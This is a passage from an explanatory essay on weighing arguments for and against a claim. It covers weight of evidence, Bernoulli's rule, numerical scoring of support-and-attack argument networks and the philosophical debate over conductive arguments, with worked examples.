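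Correct weights can still favour a false hypothesis, because fair dice sometimes show a run of sixes. Turing calculated how often to expect this when the weights follow a bell curve. In Good's example, evidence that favours the truth by an average of 16 decibans, a factor of 40, has a one in six chance of favouring it by less than 4 decibans and about a one in 740 chance of favouring the false hypothesis by more than 100 to 1.

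### Bernoulli's rule

Another rule for combining arguments also uses numbers between 0 and 1 and assumes independence, so it is easy to confuse with adding weights. It goes back to Jacob Bernoulli's work of 1713. Fox and colleagues apply it to an elderly patient who has lost weight, with two arguments that the patient has cancer. They give the arguments arbitrary strengths of 0.7 and 0.5, and combine them like this:

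0.7 + 0.5 − (0.7 × 0.5) = 0.85

One way to understand the rule is to treat each argument as either establishing the claim or establishing nothing. The first fails with probability 0.3 and the second with probability 0.5. Both fail with probability 0.15, so at least one succeeds with probability 0.85.

This calculation leaves out how common cancer is. Suppose that 0.7 and 0.5 are instead the probabilities of cancer given each symptom alone, and that the symptoms are conditionally independent. If the probability of cancer started at 0.5, the second symptom has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the probability given both symptoms stays at 0.7. If it started at 0.1, the symptoms have likelihood ratios of 21 and 9, and together they raise the probability to 0.95. Bernoulli's rule gives 0.85 in both cases.

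The rule also leaves out arguments against the claim. Fox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest combining the arguments on each side separately, then comparing the results. In the standing example, the four scores of 0.3 combine to 1 − 0.7⁴, or 0.76, just short of the 0.8 on the other side. A fifth weak argument would raise the total to 0.83. The claim therefore narrowly loses by this method, although it narrowly wins by weight of evidence. Because the two calculations start from different numbers, comparing their results does not directly test the rules.

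### The balance of evidence and the amount

A claim can be at even odds with one argument on each side or with fifty on each side. Keynes used "weight" for the amount of relevant evidence in order to capture this difference. *Imprecise Probability and the Weight of Arguments* gives the example of a forecast that tomorrow will be calm. The forecast makes wind less probable, so it has negative weight in Turing and Good's sense for the claim that tomorrow will be windy, but it adds to weight in Keynes's sense.

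Good called Keynes's concept "crummy" but showed how to quantify it by adding the weights of each piece of evidence while ignoring their signs. If every argument is worth 3 decibans, one on each side gives a total of 6, and fifty on each side gives 300. However, like a count, this total depends on how the evidence is divided. Two remarks in one testimony, worth 3 decibans for a claim and 3 against it, add 6 to the total if a historian lists them separately and nothing if the historian treats the testimony as one piece.

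When weights are added, a belief based on a hundred arguments is not always harder to shift than one based on two. If the earlier arguments leave the odds even, a further independent argument with a likelihood ratio of 2 moves them to 2 to 1 in both cases.

The belief is harder to shift when the earlier evidence also affects how much the later evidence is worth. Suppose an urn contains black and white balls in an unknown proportion, with every proportion equally probable at first, and someone draws balls and puts each one back. After one white and one black ball, the next is equally likely to be either. If it is white, the probability of white on the following draw rises to 3/5. After fifty of each, the chances are again equal, but another white ball raises the probability only to 52/103, or 50.5 per cent, because the first hundred draws have shown that the urn is probably mixed about equally.

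Testimony can work in a similar way. If fifty survivors said that a ship broke up and fifty said it did not, a historian would have good reason to think that survivors' reports of this event were little better than guesses. One more report should then carry less weight than it would have after only two reports.

The amount of evidence might also help someone decide when to stop looking for more. Keynes raised this question and found no clear principle for answering it. Good argued that it depends on the effort and expense of getting more evidence and on how much harm a mistake would do. A judge who already puts the odds of guilt at a million to one will end the hearing, because further evidence is not worth the time.

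### A hundred premises

Pollock's bridge example is an objection to any method that measures an argument's strength by probability, because if each of a hundred measurements is very probably correct, at least one is still probably wrong. Pollock also used it against the Dempster–Shafer theory, a rival system for measuring belief. If he is right, the weights being added should not be based on probabilities.

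In *Arguments and Their Strength* (2014), Verheij replies by accepting that premises can be probable individually but improbable together. He takes the strength of an argument to be the probability of its conclusion given its premises, and denies that having good reasons for each of two conclusions always means having a good reason for both together. For example, if two witnesses accuse different suspects of a crime, each accusation has some support, but the claim that both suspects did it may have none.

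The same reply lets Verheij keep the belief that any given ticket in a fair lottery will lose, which Pollock had to give up. Having good reasons to believe that each ticket will lose does not give us a reason to believe that they will all lose together.

The weakest link principle also has trouble with contradictions. Suppose some evidence makes a claim 70 per cent probable and its denial 30 per cent probable. As Verheij points out, taking the minimum would give the claim and its denial together a strength of 0.3, even though they cannot both be true. Pollock could reply that a defeated argument has no strength left, but he would need his theory of defeat to reach the value of zero that probability gives directly.

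Verheij does not discuss the engineer, but the girder's safety margin allows a probabilistic answer. If the design can tolerate any three wrong measurements, the probability that it is safe is about .98, though the probability that all hundred are right is only .37. The low figure is a useful warning and not an absurd result, because someone who insisted that all hundred were right would probably be mistaken.

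The reply makes reasoning harder, because a person who believes a hundred things for good reasons has to keep track of how the uncertainty builds up when combining those beliefs. Pollock chose the minimum partly because it is quick to compute, and Verheij deliberately leaves computation out of his account. Probability may therefore be the right standard for judging Pollock's shortcut without being a practical replacement for it.

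Pollock also used mathematics to argue that justification is not probability. A necessary truth has a probability of 1, so if justification were probability, people would have been justified in believing Fermat's conjecture before Andrew Wiles proved it. Verheij distinguishes what is justified by an ideal standard from what anyone has actually justified. By the ideal standard the conjecture always had a strength of 1, and the actual justification came with the proof. This distinction answers the objection, but it means that the probability calculus does not describe what a mathematician in 1950 had good reason to believe, which Pollock's theory was meant to describe.

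### Where the numbers come from

A more practical objection is that people rarely know the probabilities. Turing often had to guess them. In one of his examples, three messages in an unfamiliar cipher all have V as the 17th letter and G as the 18th, and he wants to know whether a rule of the cipher puts them there. He guesses that there is a 1 in 500 chance of a rule that fixes two consecutive letters, a 1 in 15 chance that they would be the 17th and 18th, and a 1 in 676 chance that they would be V and G. Multiplied together, these give the rule a probability of about 1 in 5 million. But if the letters were random, the chance of finding the pair in all three messages would be about 1 in 309 million. The odds are therefore about 60 to 1 in favour of the rule.

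Two of those three initial figures are guesses, but this hardly matters, because even if the rule were a tenth as probable at the start as Turing thought, the odds would still be 6 to 1 in its favour. Strong evidence can make up for a poor starting estimate, but the 2 decibans in the standing example are too little evidence to do so.

Turing points out a more serious weakness himself, that his calculation considers only two possibilities. The cipher might use V and G on that day and another pair the next, or V and G might stand for a common pair such as T and H. How probable the evidence is if a claim is false depends on what else could be true, and nobody can list every alternative. Similarly, to estimate how likely a shipwreck survivor would be to report a break if the ship had stayed whole, a historian has to think of the ways the survivor could have been mistaken.

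Good argues that the method needs less information than it seems to. In a trial, the exact combination of evidence may have a probability below 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ whether or not the accused is guilty. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities, but people may be able to judge how many times more probable the evidence is if the accused is guilty than if they are innocent. The initial odds of guilt are often harder to judge, because they are much higher if we count only the people in the village where the crime took place as possible culprits than if we count everyone in the world.

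He advises making the same judgement in more than one way. A juror could estimate the odds of guilt on all the evidence, then estimate them without the newest witness and multiply by a likelihood ratio for that witness. If the two answers differ, at least one of the estimates needs to change. It may also help to imagine that the evidence had arrived in a different order. These checks can expose inconsistent judgements, but consistent guesses can still be wrong.

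Another response is to use a range of probabilities instead of a single number. *Evaluating and selecting arguments in the context of higher order uncertainty* (Straßer and Michajlova, 2023) gives the example of a conference that will certainly allow online attendance if there is a wave of COVID in the autumn. Experts put the probability of a wave at 0.7. Nobody knows what the organisers will do if there is no wave, so the probability of online attendance is between 0.7 and 1. Straßer and Michajlova measure the strength of an argument from both the lower and the upper limit.

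Ranges are better than made-up exact figures, but they can leave a close question open. Suppose each weak argument in the standing example has a likelihood ratio between 1.5 and 2.5, and the strong argument favours the other side by a factor between 5 and 20. Starting from even odds, the probability of the claim could be anywhere from 20 to 89 per cent. The extremes are unlikely, because they require all five estimates to err in favour of the same side. Even without the extremes, estimates this rough do not establish which side has more weight.

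## Scoring networks of supporting and attacking arguments

Counting arguments and adding their weights both start from two lists, one for the claim and one against it. In a long dispute, people also argue about the arguments. Suppose a historian cites Lightoller's testimony that the *Titanic* did not break, and defends it by pointing to his rank and training. A critic objects that he was watching in the dark, and someone else replies that he was close enough to see. These remarks affect how much his testimony should count, but they don't belong on either list because they aren't evidence about the hull.

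Researchers in artificial intelligence represent a dispute over a claim as a network whose points are the claim and the arguments. Every point has a starting score from 0 to 1, which measures how acceptable it is before anyone considers the others. Each argument has a support link to whatever it supports and an attack link to whatever it attacks. A gradual semantics is a formula that uses the links to turn starting scores into final scores.

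Mossakowski and Neuhaus (2018), in *Modular Semantics and Characteristics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation Graphs*, showed that the formulas in the literature all work in two steps:

1. Aggregate. Combine the scores of an argument's direct supporters and attackers into one number, which is positive if the support is greater.
2. Adjust. Move the argument's starting score up or down according to that number.

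If the network has no loops, the calculation starts with the arguments that nothing supports or attacks, which keep their starting scores, and works inwards to the claim. An objection to an objection helps the claim by lowering the score of the objection it attacks.

Rebutting and undercutting defeaters both become attack links, but a rebutting defeater attacks the claim, while an undercutting defeater attacks one of the arguments about it. On a scale that stops at 0, an undercutter can correctly do no more than remove an argument's effect. Some networks use a scale from −1 to 1, for example to record votes for and against each argument on a website. In *Bipolar Weighted Argumentation Graphs* (Mossakowski and Neuhaus, 2016), support from an argument with a negative score counts against the claim. This gives the wrong result for undercutters. When Simon says that Herbert is incompetent, Herbert's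 testimony should stop counting, but it should not become evidence that all swans are white.

### Three formulas

The claim's starting score is w, its supporters' scores are s₁, s₂ and so on, its attackers' scores are a₁, a₂ and so on, and the result of the aggregation step is A.

- DF-QuAD comes from Rago, Toni and colleagues, in *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates*. It combines the arguments on each side by Bernoulli's rule and subtracts, so A = [1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…] − [1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…]. The final score is w + (1 − w)A if A is positive and w + wA if A is negative.
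- The quadratic energy model is the subject of *A Tutorial for Weighted Bipolar Argumentation with Continuous Dynamical Systems* (2018). It adds the scores on each side and subtracts, so A = (s₁ + s₂ + …) − (a₁ + a₂ + …). It then calculates E = A²/(1 + A²). The final score is w + (1 − w)E if A is positive and w − wE if A is negative.
- The Euler-based semantics comes from Amgoud and Ben-Naim (2018), in *Evaluation of arguments in weighted bipolar graphs*. It uses the same sum for A, and the final score is 1 − (1 − w²)/(1 + w × e^A), where e is about 2.718.

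DF-QuAD moves the claim's score a fraction A of the way towards 1 or 0. The quadratic energy model moves it a fraction E of the way. E depends on the square of A, so a small surplus has very little effect. One supporter with a score of 0.3 raises a claim's score from 0.5 to 0.65 under DF-QuAD, but only to 0.54 under the quadratic energy model.

### The standing example as a network

In the standing example, four arguments with a score of 0.3 support the claim and one with a score of 0.8 attacks it. The claim starts with a score of 0.5, which favours neither side. In the last two columns, an objection with a score of 0.4 attacks the argument against the claim.

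| Method | Support | Attack | A | Claim's final score | Strong argument after the objection | Claim's score then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DF-QuAD | 0.76 | 0.80 | −0.04 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Quadratic energy | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Euler-based | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.58 |

The claim narrowly loses under DF-QuAD and wins under the other two methods because of the aggregation step. All three methods raise the starting score when A is positive and lower it when A is negative, so the second step determines only how far the score moves. If we put DF-QuAD's A into the quadratic energy model's second step, the claim still ends just below 0.5. If we put the sum into DF-QuAD's second step, the claim rises to 0.70.

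Under Bernoulli's rule, each further supporter adds less than the one before, since it can only fill part of the gap left below 1. Four arguments of 0.3 therefore amount to 0.76 rather than their sum, 1.2. Potyka (2018), in *Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation (Technical Report)*, describes another option, top aggregation, which uses only the strongest supporter and the strongest attacker, much as Pollock did. With the Euler-based second step, top aggregation gives the claim 0.42.

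The objection to the strong argument changes the DF-QuAD verdict. It also reverses the order of the methods. DF-QuAD becomes the most favourable to the claim because the objection weakens the strong argument most under that method. In a flat list, someone could represent this objection only by lowering the 0.8 by hand.

*Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026) uses a debate about AI and jobs as an example. The claim that the effect on employment remains uncertain has a starting score of 0.5. An argument that automation will cause massive job losses, with a score of 0.9, attacks the claim. Two cautious arguments from history, with scores of 0.1 and 0.2, support it. The claim's final score is 0.19 under DF-QuAD, 0.37 under the quadratic energy model and 0.41 under the Euler-based semantics.

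They also report 0.62 for a fourth method, modelled on neural networks, as evidence that methods can give opposite results. However, the formula they print for it gives 0.35, so the claim loses under all four methods. The standing example is better evidence of a real disagreement.

The fourth method adds A to the logarithm of the claim's starting odds. If the scores are weights of evidence, this is Good's formula. But a score cannot be more than 1, and with natural logarithms a weight of 1 is a likelihood ratio of about 2.7, so the scale cannot represent the strong argument in the standing example, which has a ratio of 10 to 1. Alfano and colleagues object that under this method a claim with a starting score of 1 keeps that score however strong its attackers are. The same is true of probability, where no finite weight of evidence can lower a probability of exactly 1, so perhaps nobody should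 start a disputed claim at 1.

### Where the starting scores come from

The formulas need a starting score for every argument, and a poor choice of scores can matter as much as the choice of formula. Potyka suggests using the reputation of an argument's source, or the number of likes or retweets the argument has received. Mossakowski and Neuhaus built a prototype that used web search results. Likes and search results measure an argument's popularity, which is closer to its persuasiveness than to how well it supports its conclusion. *Have You Been Convinced?* (2026), which applies network scoring to online debates, describes the choice of starting scores as underexplored, because most earlier work used small, hand-built networks.

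Spaans (2021), in *Intrinsic Argument Strength in Structured Argumentation*, scores an argument from its own premises and steps. Each has a weight from 0 to 1, where 1 means certain. One method multiplies the weights, and another, the weakest-link method, takes the lowest, as Pollock did. Spaans's example starts from a premise that is certain, takes a defeasible step of weight 1/4, then adds a premise of weight 1/2 and deduces the conclusion. The argument's strength is 1/8 by multiplication and 1/4 by weakest link.

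Spaans compares the two methods by 13 principles. Multiplication satisfies all of them except the one that requires the weakest link. The weakest link method fails four, including the principle that an argument gets weaker when it gains another uncertain premise. These counts do little to settle the old disagreement about Pollock's bridge, because anyone who agrees with Pollock will reject the four principles.

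Choosing between the weakest link method and multiplication can reverse a verdict. If the strong argument in the standing example has two links, with weights of 0.8 and 0.9, the weakest link method gives it a score of 0.8, and the claim loses under DF-QuAD. Multiplication gives the argument 0.72, and the claim wins with a score of 0.52.

Spaans mentions the possible objection that the approach penalizes a defeasible argument twice, because its uncertain steps lower its starting score and also leave it open to attack. The objection is fair when the attack only repeats a doubt already included in the starting score. If a historian gives Lightoller's testimony a lower score because he was watching in the dark, the critic's remark about the dark should not lower it again, though a new reason for doubt could.

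The scoring formulas also don't provide a rule for deciding which links are support links. Spaans gives the argument "Tweety is a bird, so Tweety is yellow" a weight of 0.05, because few birds are yellow. If we enter it in a network as a supporter with that score, it will slightly raise the score of "Tweety is yellow". Yet if only one bird in twenty is yellow, the fact that Tweety is a bird is a better reason to think that Tweety is not yellow. Pollock avoided this problem by counting a statistical argument as a reason only if the probability was at least .5, and a network needs some rule of this kind.

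### Arguments that attack each other

Rebuttal is mutual, so a network that shows both attacks contains a loop. A program has to recalculate the scores repeatedly until they settle. Suppose Jones says it is raining, Smith says it is not, and each report starts with a score of 0.8. Both reports settle at 0.44 under DF-QuAD, 0.59 under the quadratic energy model and 0.74 under the Euler-based semantics. Pollock's subtraction would leave both with 0.

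The higher scores look odd as measures of support, because two contradictory statements cannot both be more likely than not. A user who accepted every argument scoring above 0.5 would accept both reports under two of the methods. The scores are useful for comparing arguments, but using a fixed threshold for belief is risky when the network has loops.

Sometimes the scores never settle. If both reports start at 1, DF-QuAD reduces both to 0 in the next round. Neither then has an effective attacker, so both return to 1, and the cycle repeats forever. Mossakowski and Neuhaus proved that no method that aggregates by adding can settle on every network, and they proposed other methods that can. Potyka found that the usual ways of guaranteeing that scores settle also limit how far arguments can move a claim from its starting score. He recommends changing all the scores gradually instead of in jumps.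 Both reports in the example then move gradually to 0.5 and stay there. According to the 2018 tutorial, no one had yet found a network on which the gradual version fails, but there was no general proof.

### Principles for choosing a formula

Since the formulas disagree, researchers have tried to choose between them by stating principles that a good formula should satisfy. Several concern what happens when one thing in the network changes:

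- Adding a supporter should never lower the claim's score. A strict version requires the score to rise, unless it is already at the top of the scale.
- Strengthening an attacker should lower the score.
- Adding a supporter and an attacker of equal strength should change nothing. Researchers call this principle Franklin, and it is the cancelling step from his letter to Priestley.
- If the supporters and attackers match each other exactly, the claim should keep its starting score. The usual name for this is balance.
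- Enough arguments on one side should be able to bring the score as close to 0 or 1 as anyone likes. Potyka calls this open-mindedness.

For claims that start strictly between 0 and 1, the three methods compare as follows:

| Principle | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy | Euler-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| A further supporter never lowers the score | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A further supporter always raises it | Not if another supporter has a score of 1 | Yes | Yes |
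| A stronger attacker always lowers it | Not if another attacker has a score of 1 | Yes | Yes |
| An equal supporter and attacker cancel | No | Yes | Yes |
| Matching sides leave the starting score | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Enough arguments can bring the score close to 0 or 1 | No | Yes | Close to 1 only |

Published tables can seem to disagree about DF-QuAD. Alfano and colleagues list it as failing the principle about adding supporters, while *Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) lists it as satisfying the ordinary version of that principle and failing the strict one. The second description is more accurate, because once one supporter has a score of 1, the combined support is at its maximum and more supporters cannot raise it.

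The failure to cancel matters more because it also affects ordinary scores. If we add a supporter and an attacker that both have a score of c, DF-QuAD multiplies A by 1 − c. A pair with a score of 0.5 therefore halves the surplus on whichever side was ahead, and a pair with a score of 1 removes it. In an example from Alfano and colleagues, a claim starts at 1 and has one attacker with a score of 1, so DF-QuAD reduces the claim to 0. Adding another attacker and a supporter, both with a score of 1, returns the claim to 1.

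The methods also differ in open-mindedness in the running example. With forty weak supporters instead of four, the claim would reach 0.996 under the quadratic energy model but only 0.60 under DF-QuAD, where the strong attacker limits the score no matter how many supporters are added. Under the Euler-based semantics, a score cannot fall below the square of its starting value, so no number of attackers can bring a claim from 0.5 to below 0.25, although enough supporters can bring it close to 1.

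The quadratic energy model is the best of the three by this table, though the principles have less authority than the table suggests. This is partly because papers that propose a new method tend to include a list of principles that suits it. *Evaluation of Arguments in Weighted Bipolar Graphs* presents the Euler-based method as satisfying every principle in the paper's own list. But the method fails open-mindedness and the equal treatment of support and attack, two principles that Potyka added later.

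Mossakowski and Neuhaus divide the principles into structural ones, which define the kind of formula under study, essential ones, which any sensible formula should satisfy, and optional ones, which depend on a philosophical choice. They classify Franklin's principle as optional and doubt that everyone will agree on a single formula. Their comparison leaves out the principles about whether the number or the quality of arguments matters more, which would decide the standing example. The usual principle for when support wins applies only if each attacker can be paired with a different supporter that is at least as strong, and every supporter in the example is weaker than the attacker. The principle for when attack wins applies only if there is a separate attacker for each supporter, and the example has only one attacker. Either verdict on the claim is therefore consistent with both principles.

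### A dispute about cancelling

Alfano and colleagues think that supporting and attacking arguments can cancel each other out too much. Under the quadratic energy model, two attackers with a score of 1 reduce a claim from 1 to 0.2. Adding five supporters and five attackers, all with a score of 1, leaves the claim at 0.2, as would adding a thousand of each. They argue that the score should reflect how evenly the arguments are now divided.

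They fix this by multiplying A by its own size and dividing by the total amount of support and attack, or by the larger of the two. With five extra arguments on each side, the claim rises to 0.9 with the first version and to about 0.75 with the second. Their new methods satisfy all twelve principles on their list. Franklin's principle is not on it, and the new methods violate that principle by design.

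Adding weights of evidence supports the older formula. If the arguments are conditionally independent and equally weighty, seven arguments opposed by five provide as much evidence as two opposed by none. The new formula makes more sense when disagreement is a sign that the arguments are unreliable, as when fifty survivors contradict fifty others. But then the better response is to lower the scores of the individual reports, since a formula uses only the numbers, which don't show why the two sides disagree.

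In the standing example, the new version of the quadratic energy model gives the claim 0.50 or 0.51, depending on the divisor. The change never alters the sign of A, so the claim still wins, but by a very small margin.

### Prakken's criticism of the principles

Prakken argues that most of the principles for ranking arguments rest on intuition, and that the people who propose them rarely specify what kind of strength they mean. To test the principles, he ranks arguments by dialectical strength, or openness to challenge. He compares arguments first by their current standing. If two have equal standing, the stronger is the one with fewer points at which an opponent could still successfully attack it. He checks a long list of principles and finds that only one holds in general. It ranks an argument whose objections have all been answered above one whose single objection is unanswered.

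One of the principles that fail is that an argument without objections always beats an argument with objections. Suppose someone has already raised the only possible objection to one argument, and it has received an indisputable reply. Another argument faces no objections so far, but an opponent could still raise a good one. The first argument is safer, although the principle ranks it lower.

Prakken considers the objection that the principles were never meant for dialectical strength. He answers that the people who proposed them seldom say so, and that some principles compare a network before and after someone adds arguments to it, which suggests an interest in how a debate develops. This justifies his test, but it doesn't refute the principles as standards for a different purpose. Someone who wants to know how well the present arguments support a claim can accept that an unanswered objection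 counts and a merely possible one does not. Prakken notes that some of the scoring methods appear to be intended for contextual strength. His results also mostly concern networks that contain only attacks, although he reports largely negative results for a version with numerical scores.

He also points out that, whatever kind of strength a formula measures, a participant can gain by raising as many objections as possible, even nonsensical ones, if the number of objections lowers an argument's score. Most methods offer some protection because they give no effect to arguments with a score of 0. But a poor objection may score slightly above 0 until someone answers it. A hundred objections with a score of 0.05 would bring a claim from 0.5 to 0.02 under the quadratic energy model and to 0.003 under DF-QuAD. The Euler-based semantics would lower it no further than 0.25. Top aggregation would barely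 change the claim's score, but it would also ignore a hundred pieces of independent evidence.

Prakken recommends testing abstract formulas on arguments with an internal structure. Spaans had already used that structure to set starting scores, and *On Gradual Semantics for Assumption-Based Argumentation* (2025) applies two-step scoring to a system that builds arguments from explicit assumptions and rules. Structure can help when there are many objections, since a program can detect that fifty of them depend on the same false assumption, but it doesn't help when the objections are separate and no one has examined them.

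### How much a group of arguments contributes

People who use a network often want to know which arguments were responsible for the result. The simplest test is to remove an argument and see how much the claim's score changes. *Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles* (Naudot, Brännström and colleagues, 2026) extends this test to groups of arguments, such as all those put forward by one participant.

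The standing example shows why groups of arguments need separate treatment. Under DF-QuAD, removing one weak argument lowers the claim's score by 0.05, but removing all four lowers it by 0.38, which is more than the 0.21 sum of their separate effects. Removing just one has little effect because the other three still provide most of the support. Under the quadratic energy model, the score falls by 0.06 for one argument and 0.26 for all four, which is nearly proportional.

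Naudot and colleagues found that a group of arguments can even have the opposite effect to each argument in it. In their example, which uses the quadratic energy model, removing either of two arguments raises the claim's score, but removing both lowers it. So either argument alone would help the claim more than the two do together, much as heat and rain together can be a weaker reason to stay at home than either alone.

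They propose a principle called consistency, under which two groups that each raise a claim's score should also raise it together, and likewise for groups that lower it. They test four ways of measuring a group's contribution with five scoring methods, including the three above. Three of the measures, including one based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players, break the principle under every method. The fourth measure satisfies consistency, but it records only the largest effect of a small change to one member's starting score, so it does not measure the group's joint effect.

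This reversal requires indirect links, because in all of these methods adding an argument that only supports the claim directly never lowers the score. For example, two arguments might support the claim and also support several objections to it that remain negligible until both arguments are present. A network can therefore represent a joint case that is weaker than its individual arguments, as Prakken's account of accrual requires, but only if the person who builds it already knows that the arguments interfere with each other and adds links to represent this.

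## Weighing by judgement, without a formula

The scoring formulas work only if someone supplies a number for every argument. Some philosophers instead hold that one set of reasons can outweigh another even if no calculation shows it, and that a sensible person can judge when this happens.

### Conductive arguments

The philosopher Carl Wellman introduced the terms for this view in his 1971 book *Challenge and Response*, which is about how people justify moral claims. He thought that much moral reasoning is neither deductive nor inductive, and he called it "conduction". A conductive argument draws a conclusion about a case from facts about that case alone, and those facts support the conclusion without proving it.

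Possin (2016), in *Conductive Arguments*, lists Wellman's three patterns of conductive argument. The first gives a single reason, the second gives several independent reasons, and the third also acknowledges reasons against the conclusion. In one of Wellman's examples of the third pattern, a parent's lawn needs cutting, but a film that is ideal for children is showing and will be gone tomorrow. Wellman concludes that the parent ought to take their son to see it.

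The two reasons for going count separately. If the film were showing for another month, it would still be ideal for children, though the case for going today would be weaker. The long grass is still a reason to stay at home, even if the other two reasons outweigh it. The parent may think they can mow the lawn tomorrow but can't see the film then. That helps explain the judgement, but it doesn't measure how much each reason weighs.

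Wellman rejected the image of a balance with the pros in one pan and the cons in the other, because it suggests that everyone would get the same result. He compared weighing reasons to lifting objects by hand and feeling which is heavier. *Wellman And Govier On Weighing Considerations In Conductive Pro And Contra Arguments* (2010) develops the comparison. If a group lifted the same objects, most would agree about which were heavy, and they would make allowances for the very strong and the very frail. So judgements of weight could be approximate without being merely personal.

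However, a person who judges an object's weight by hand can check it on a scale, and Wellman accepted that there is no such instrument for weighing reasons. Someone unsure of a judgement can only think the argument through again, a check he called "notoriously unreliable", and expose it to other people's criticism.

Turning the judgements into numbers does not supply the missing scale. The 2010 paper gives the example of a claim with four strong reasons for it, and five moderate and five weak reasons against it. If strong, moderate and weak reasons score 3, 2 and 1, the claim loses by 12 to 15. If they score 10, 5 and 2, it wins by 40 to 35. Calling reasons "strong" or "weak" gives no basis for choosing between these sets of numbers. (The paper swaps the two results, but this doesn't affect its point.)

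### Govier's test of strength

The Canadian philosopher Trudy Govier made conductive arguments widely known through her textbook *A Practical Study of Argument*. She agrees that nobody can literally measure the strength of reasons, but thinks that people can judge it in an orderly way. Hitchcock (2013), in *Appeals to Considerations*, sets out her procedure, which is roughly this:

1. Check that the premises are acceptable.
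2. Check that each premise counts in favour of the conclusion, and judge how strong a reason it is.
3. Check that the objections the arguer admits really count against the conclusion.
4. Look for objections that the arguer has left out.
5. Judge whether the reasons together outweigh the objections together, and try to give grounds for that judgement.

The last step only restates the problem, but Govier offers a test for the strength of a single reason. Each reason relies on a general principle that holds, other things being equal. The fewer exceptions the principle has, the stronger the reason.

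Govier's main example is an argument for legalising voluntary euthanasia for terminally ill patients. One reason given is that it would cut social costs, which relies on the principle that, other things being equal, a practice that cuts social costs should be legal. But abolishing schools for the blind or ending pensions for everyone over eighty would also cut costs, and few people would support either. The principle has many exceptions, so Govier considers the reason weak. Another reason is that euthanasia would save many patients from unbearable pain, and she considers this one comparatively strong.

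Harald Wohlrapp, a philosopher at the University of Hamburg, doubts that anyone can count the exceptions to a general principle, since there can be arbitrarily many. The 2010 paper replies that nobody needs to count them, because people know from experience that societies often bear a cost for the sake of something else but seldom knowingly tolerate unbearable pain just to save money.

Robert Pinto, another philosopher of argument, has a more serious objection, which Hitchcock finds convincing. To recognise schools for the blind as an exception, a person must already have judged that the children's needs outweigh the savings. The test therefore presupposes that people can compare reasons. It can still be useful, because easy comparisons may help with a hard one, but it cannot explain how people make the easy comparisons.

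Pinto's proposal uses only comparisons. A person asks which of any two features they would rather have, and whether that preference is slight, moderate or strong. They also consider how far each feature is present and how risky it is to rely on each reason. This improves on Govier's test, under which cost-cutting would count as equally weak however large the saving was. Hitchcock thinks the proposal is promising but undeveloped.

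He also doubts that anyone could carry out Govier's full procedure. By his count, an argument with three reasons and two objections requires nine judgements of quantity, each of which could be wrong. Govier does not complete the last step for the euthanasia argument. Hitchcock suggests that trained evaluators could apply her method separately to the same arguments to see whether they reach the same verdicts.

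Weighing may also be the wrong response to some objections. Critics of legal euthanasia, for example, point to the danger of abuse. Hitchcock observes that people would ordinarily treat this danger as a reason to add conditions to the proposal, rather than weigh it against the benefits. Oregon's Death with Dignity Act deals with such dangers by requiring a second physician's confirmation, repeated requests and minimum waiting periods.

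### Does anyone really weigh reasons?

Wohlrapp goes further and denies that a discussion of pros and cons reaches its conclusion by weighing at all. He sees a list of pros and cons as a record of an unfinished discussion. In *Replies to Commentators on The Concept of Argument*, Wohlrapp (2017) says that people who stop at the list and declare one side heavier are usually making "a blunt decision". He thinks they should continue until no objection to the conclusion remains open.

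In his view, many disagreements persist because people approach an issue within different "frames", each of which leaves out some aspects of it. They can make progress by criticising a frame, ranking the frames, harmonising them or combining them. In one of his examples, a couple is choosing a babysitter, and the wife cares most about reliability while the husband wants to give a troubled young person a chance. They might agree to hire the young person for afternoons when one of them is working at home, which would satisfy both concerns without their having to decide which matters more.

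Govier (2017), in *Issues of Logicism and Objectivity*, replies that "weighing" is at most a dead metaphor, no more misleading than Wohlrapp's "frame". She accepts that importance often depends on one's position, since a two-hundred-dollar cost may rule out a project for a struggling charity but hardly matter to a wealthy donor. But she insists that some considerations really are more important than others. Wohlrapp agrees, but asks how she would show it. He argues that a ranking is justified when no objections to it remain open.

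This answer still requires judgement. People have to decide whether an objection is settled, and ranking two frames looks much like comparing the importance of two considerations. Wohlrapp's method works best when people can change the proposal, as the couple can, but people cannot amend a factual claim to suit both sides. Before 1985, each account of how the *Titanic* sank faced serious objections, and a historian who needed a view had to form one while those objections were still open.

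### Are conductive arguments a separate kind?

The philosopher Jonathan Adler argued that conductive arguments are impossible. Blair (2013), in *Are conductive arguments really not possible?*, summarises his argument as a conflict between two commitments. The arguer draws the conclusion while the considerations against it still count, but also accepts the conclusion as true and believes it without further reference to the premises. Adler would say that if the lawn still counts against going to the film, the parent cannot simply conclude that they ought to go.

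One reply to Adler's objection is that an outweighed reason can keep its force. The parent who goes to the film still has a reason to cut the grass tomorrow. Similarly, in Pollock's example of the two forecasters, a listener can believe that it will rain but be less confident because one of them disagrees. The objection works only if accepting a conclusion requires treating the question as closed.

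Possin accepts that people reason from pros and cons, but denies that they use a special "conductive" kind of argument when they do. Suppose someone draws 1,000 marbles at random from a jar, putting each one back, and 90 per cent are red. They would naturally predict that the next will be red, even though 10 per cent were not. This is ordinary induction, but it includes a reason for the conclusion and an acknowledged reason against it, so it would also be conductive under a loose definition.

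Hitchcock avoids this problem by counting an argument as conductive only if its conclusion assigns something a status that depends on features like those in the premises. For example, whether a hotel is worth a second visit depends on features such as its setting and the cleanliness of its beach, so if two hotels are alike in every other respect, either both are worth a second visit or neither is. An argument from symptoms to pregnancy does not qualify, because the symptoms are only signs of pregnancy, which a test can detect independently. Conductive arguments in this sense are still common. Hitchcock found that they made up 28 per cent of a sample of 50 arguments from library books and 49 per cent of 37 arguments from callers to radio talk shows.

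On his definition, an argument from survivors' testimony that the *Titanic* broke up is not conductive, because examining the wreck could settle the matter independently. Govier's definition is broader and allows conclusions about causes and explanations. The difference affects how far anyone can check a judgement. A historian who weighed the testimony in 1984 could learn a year later whether the verdict was right, but a guest who weighed the beach against the food has no such independent check.

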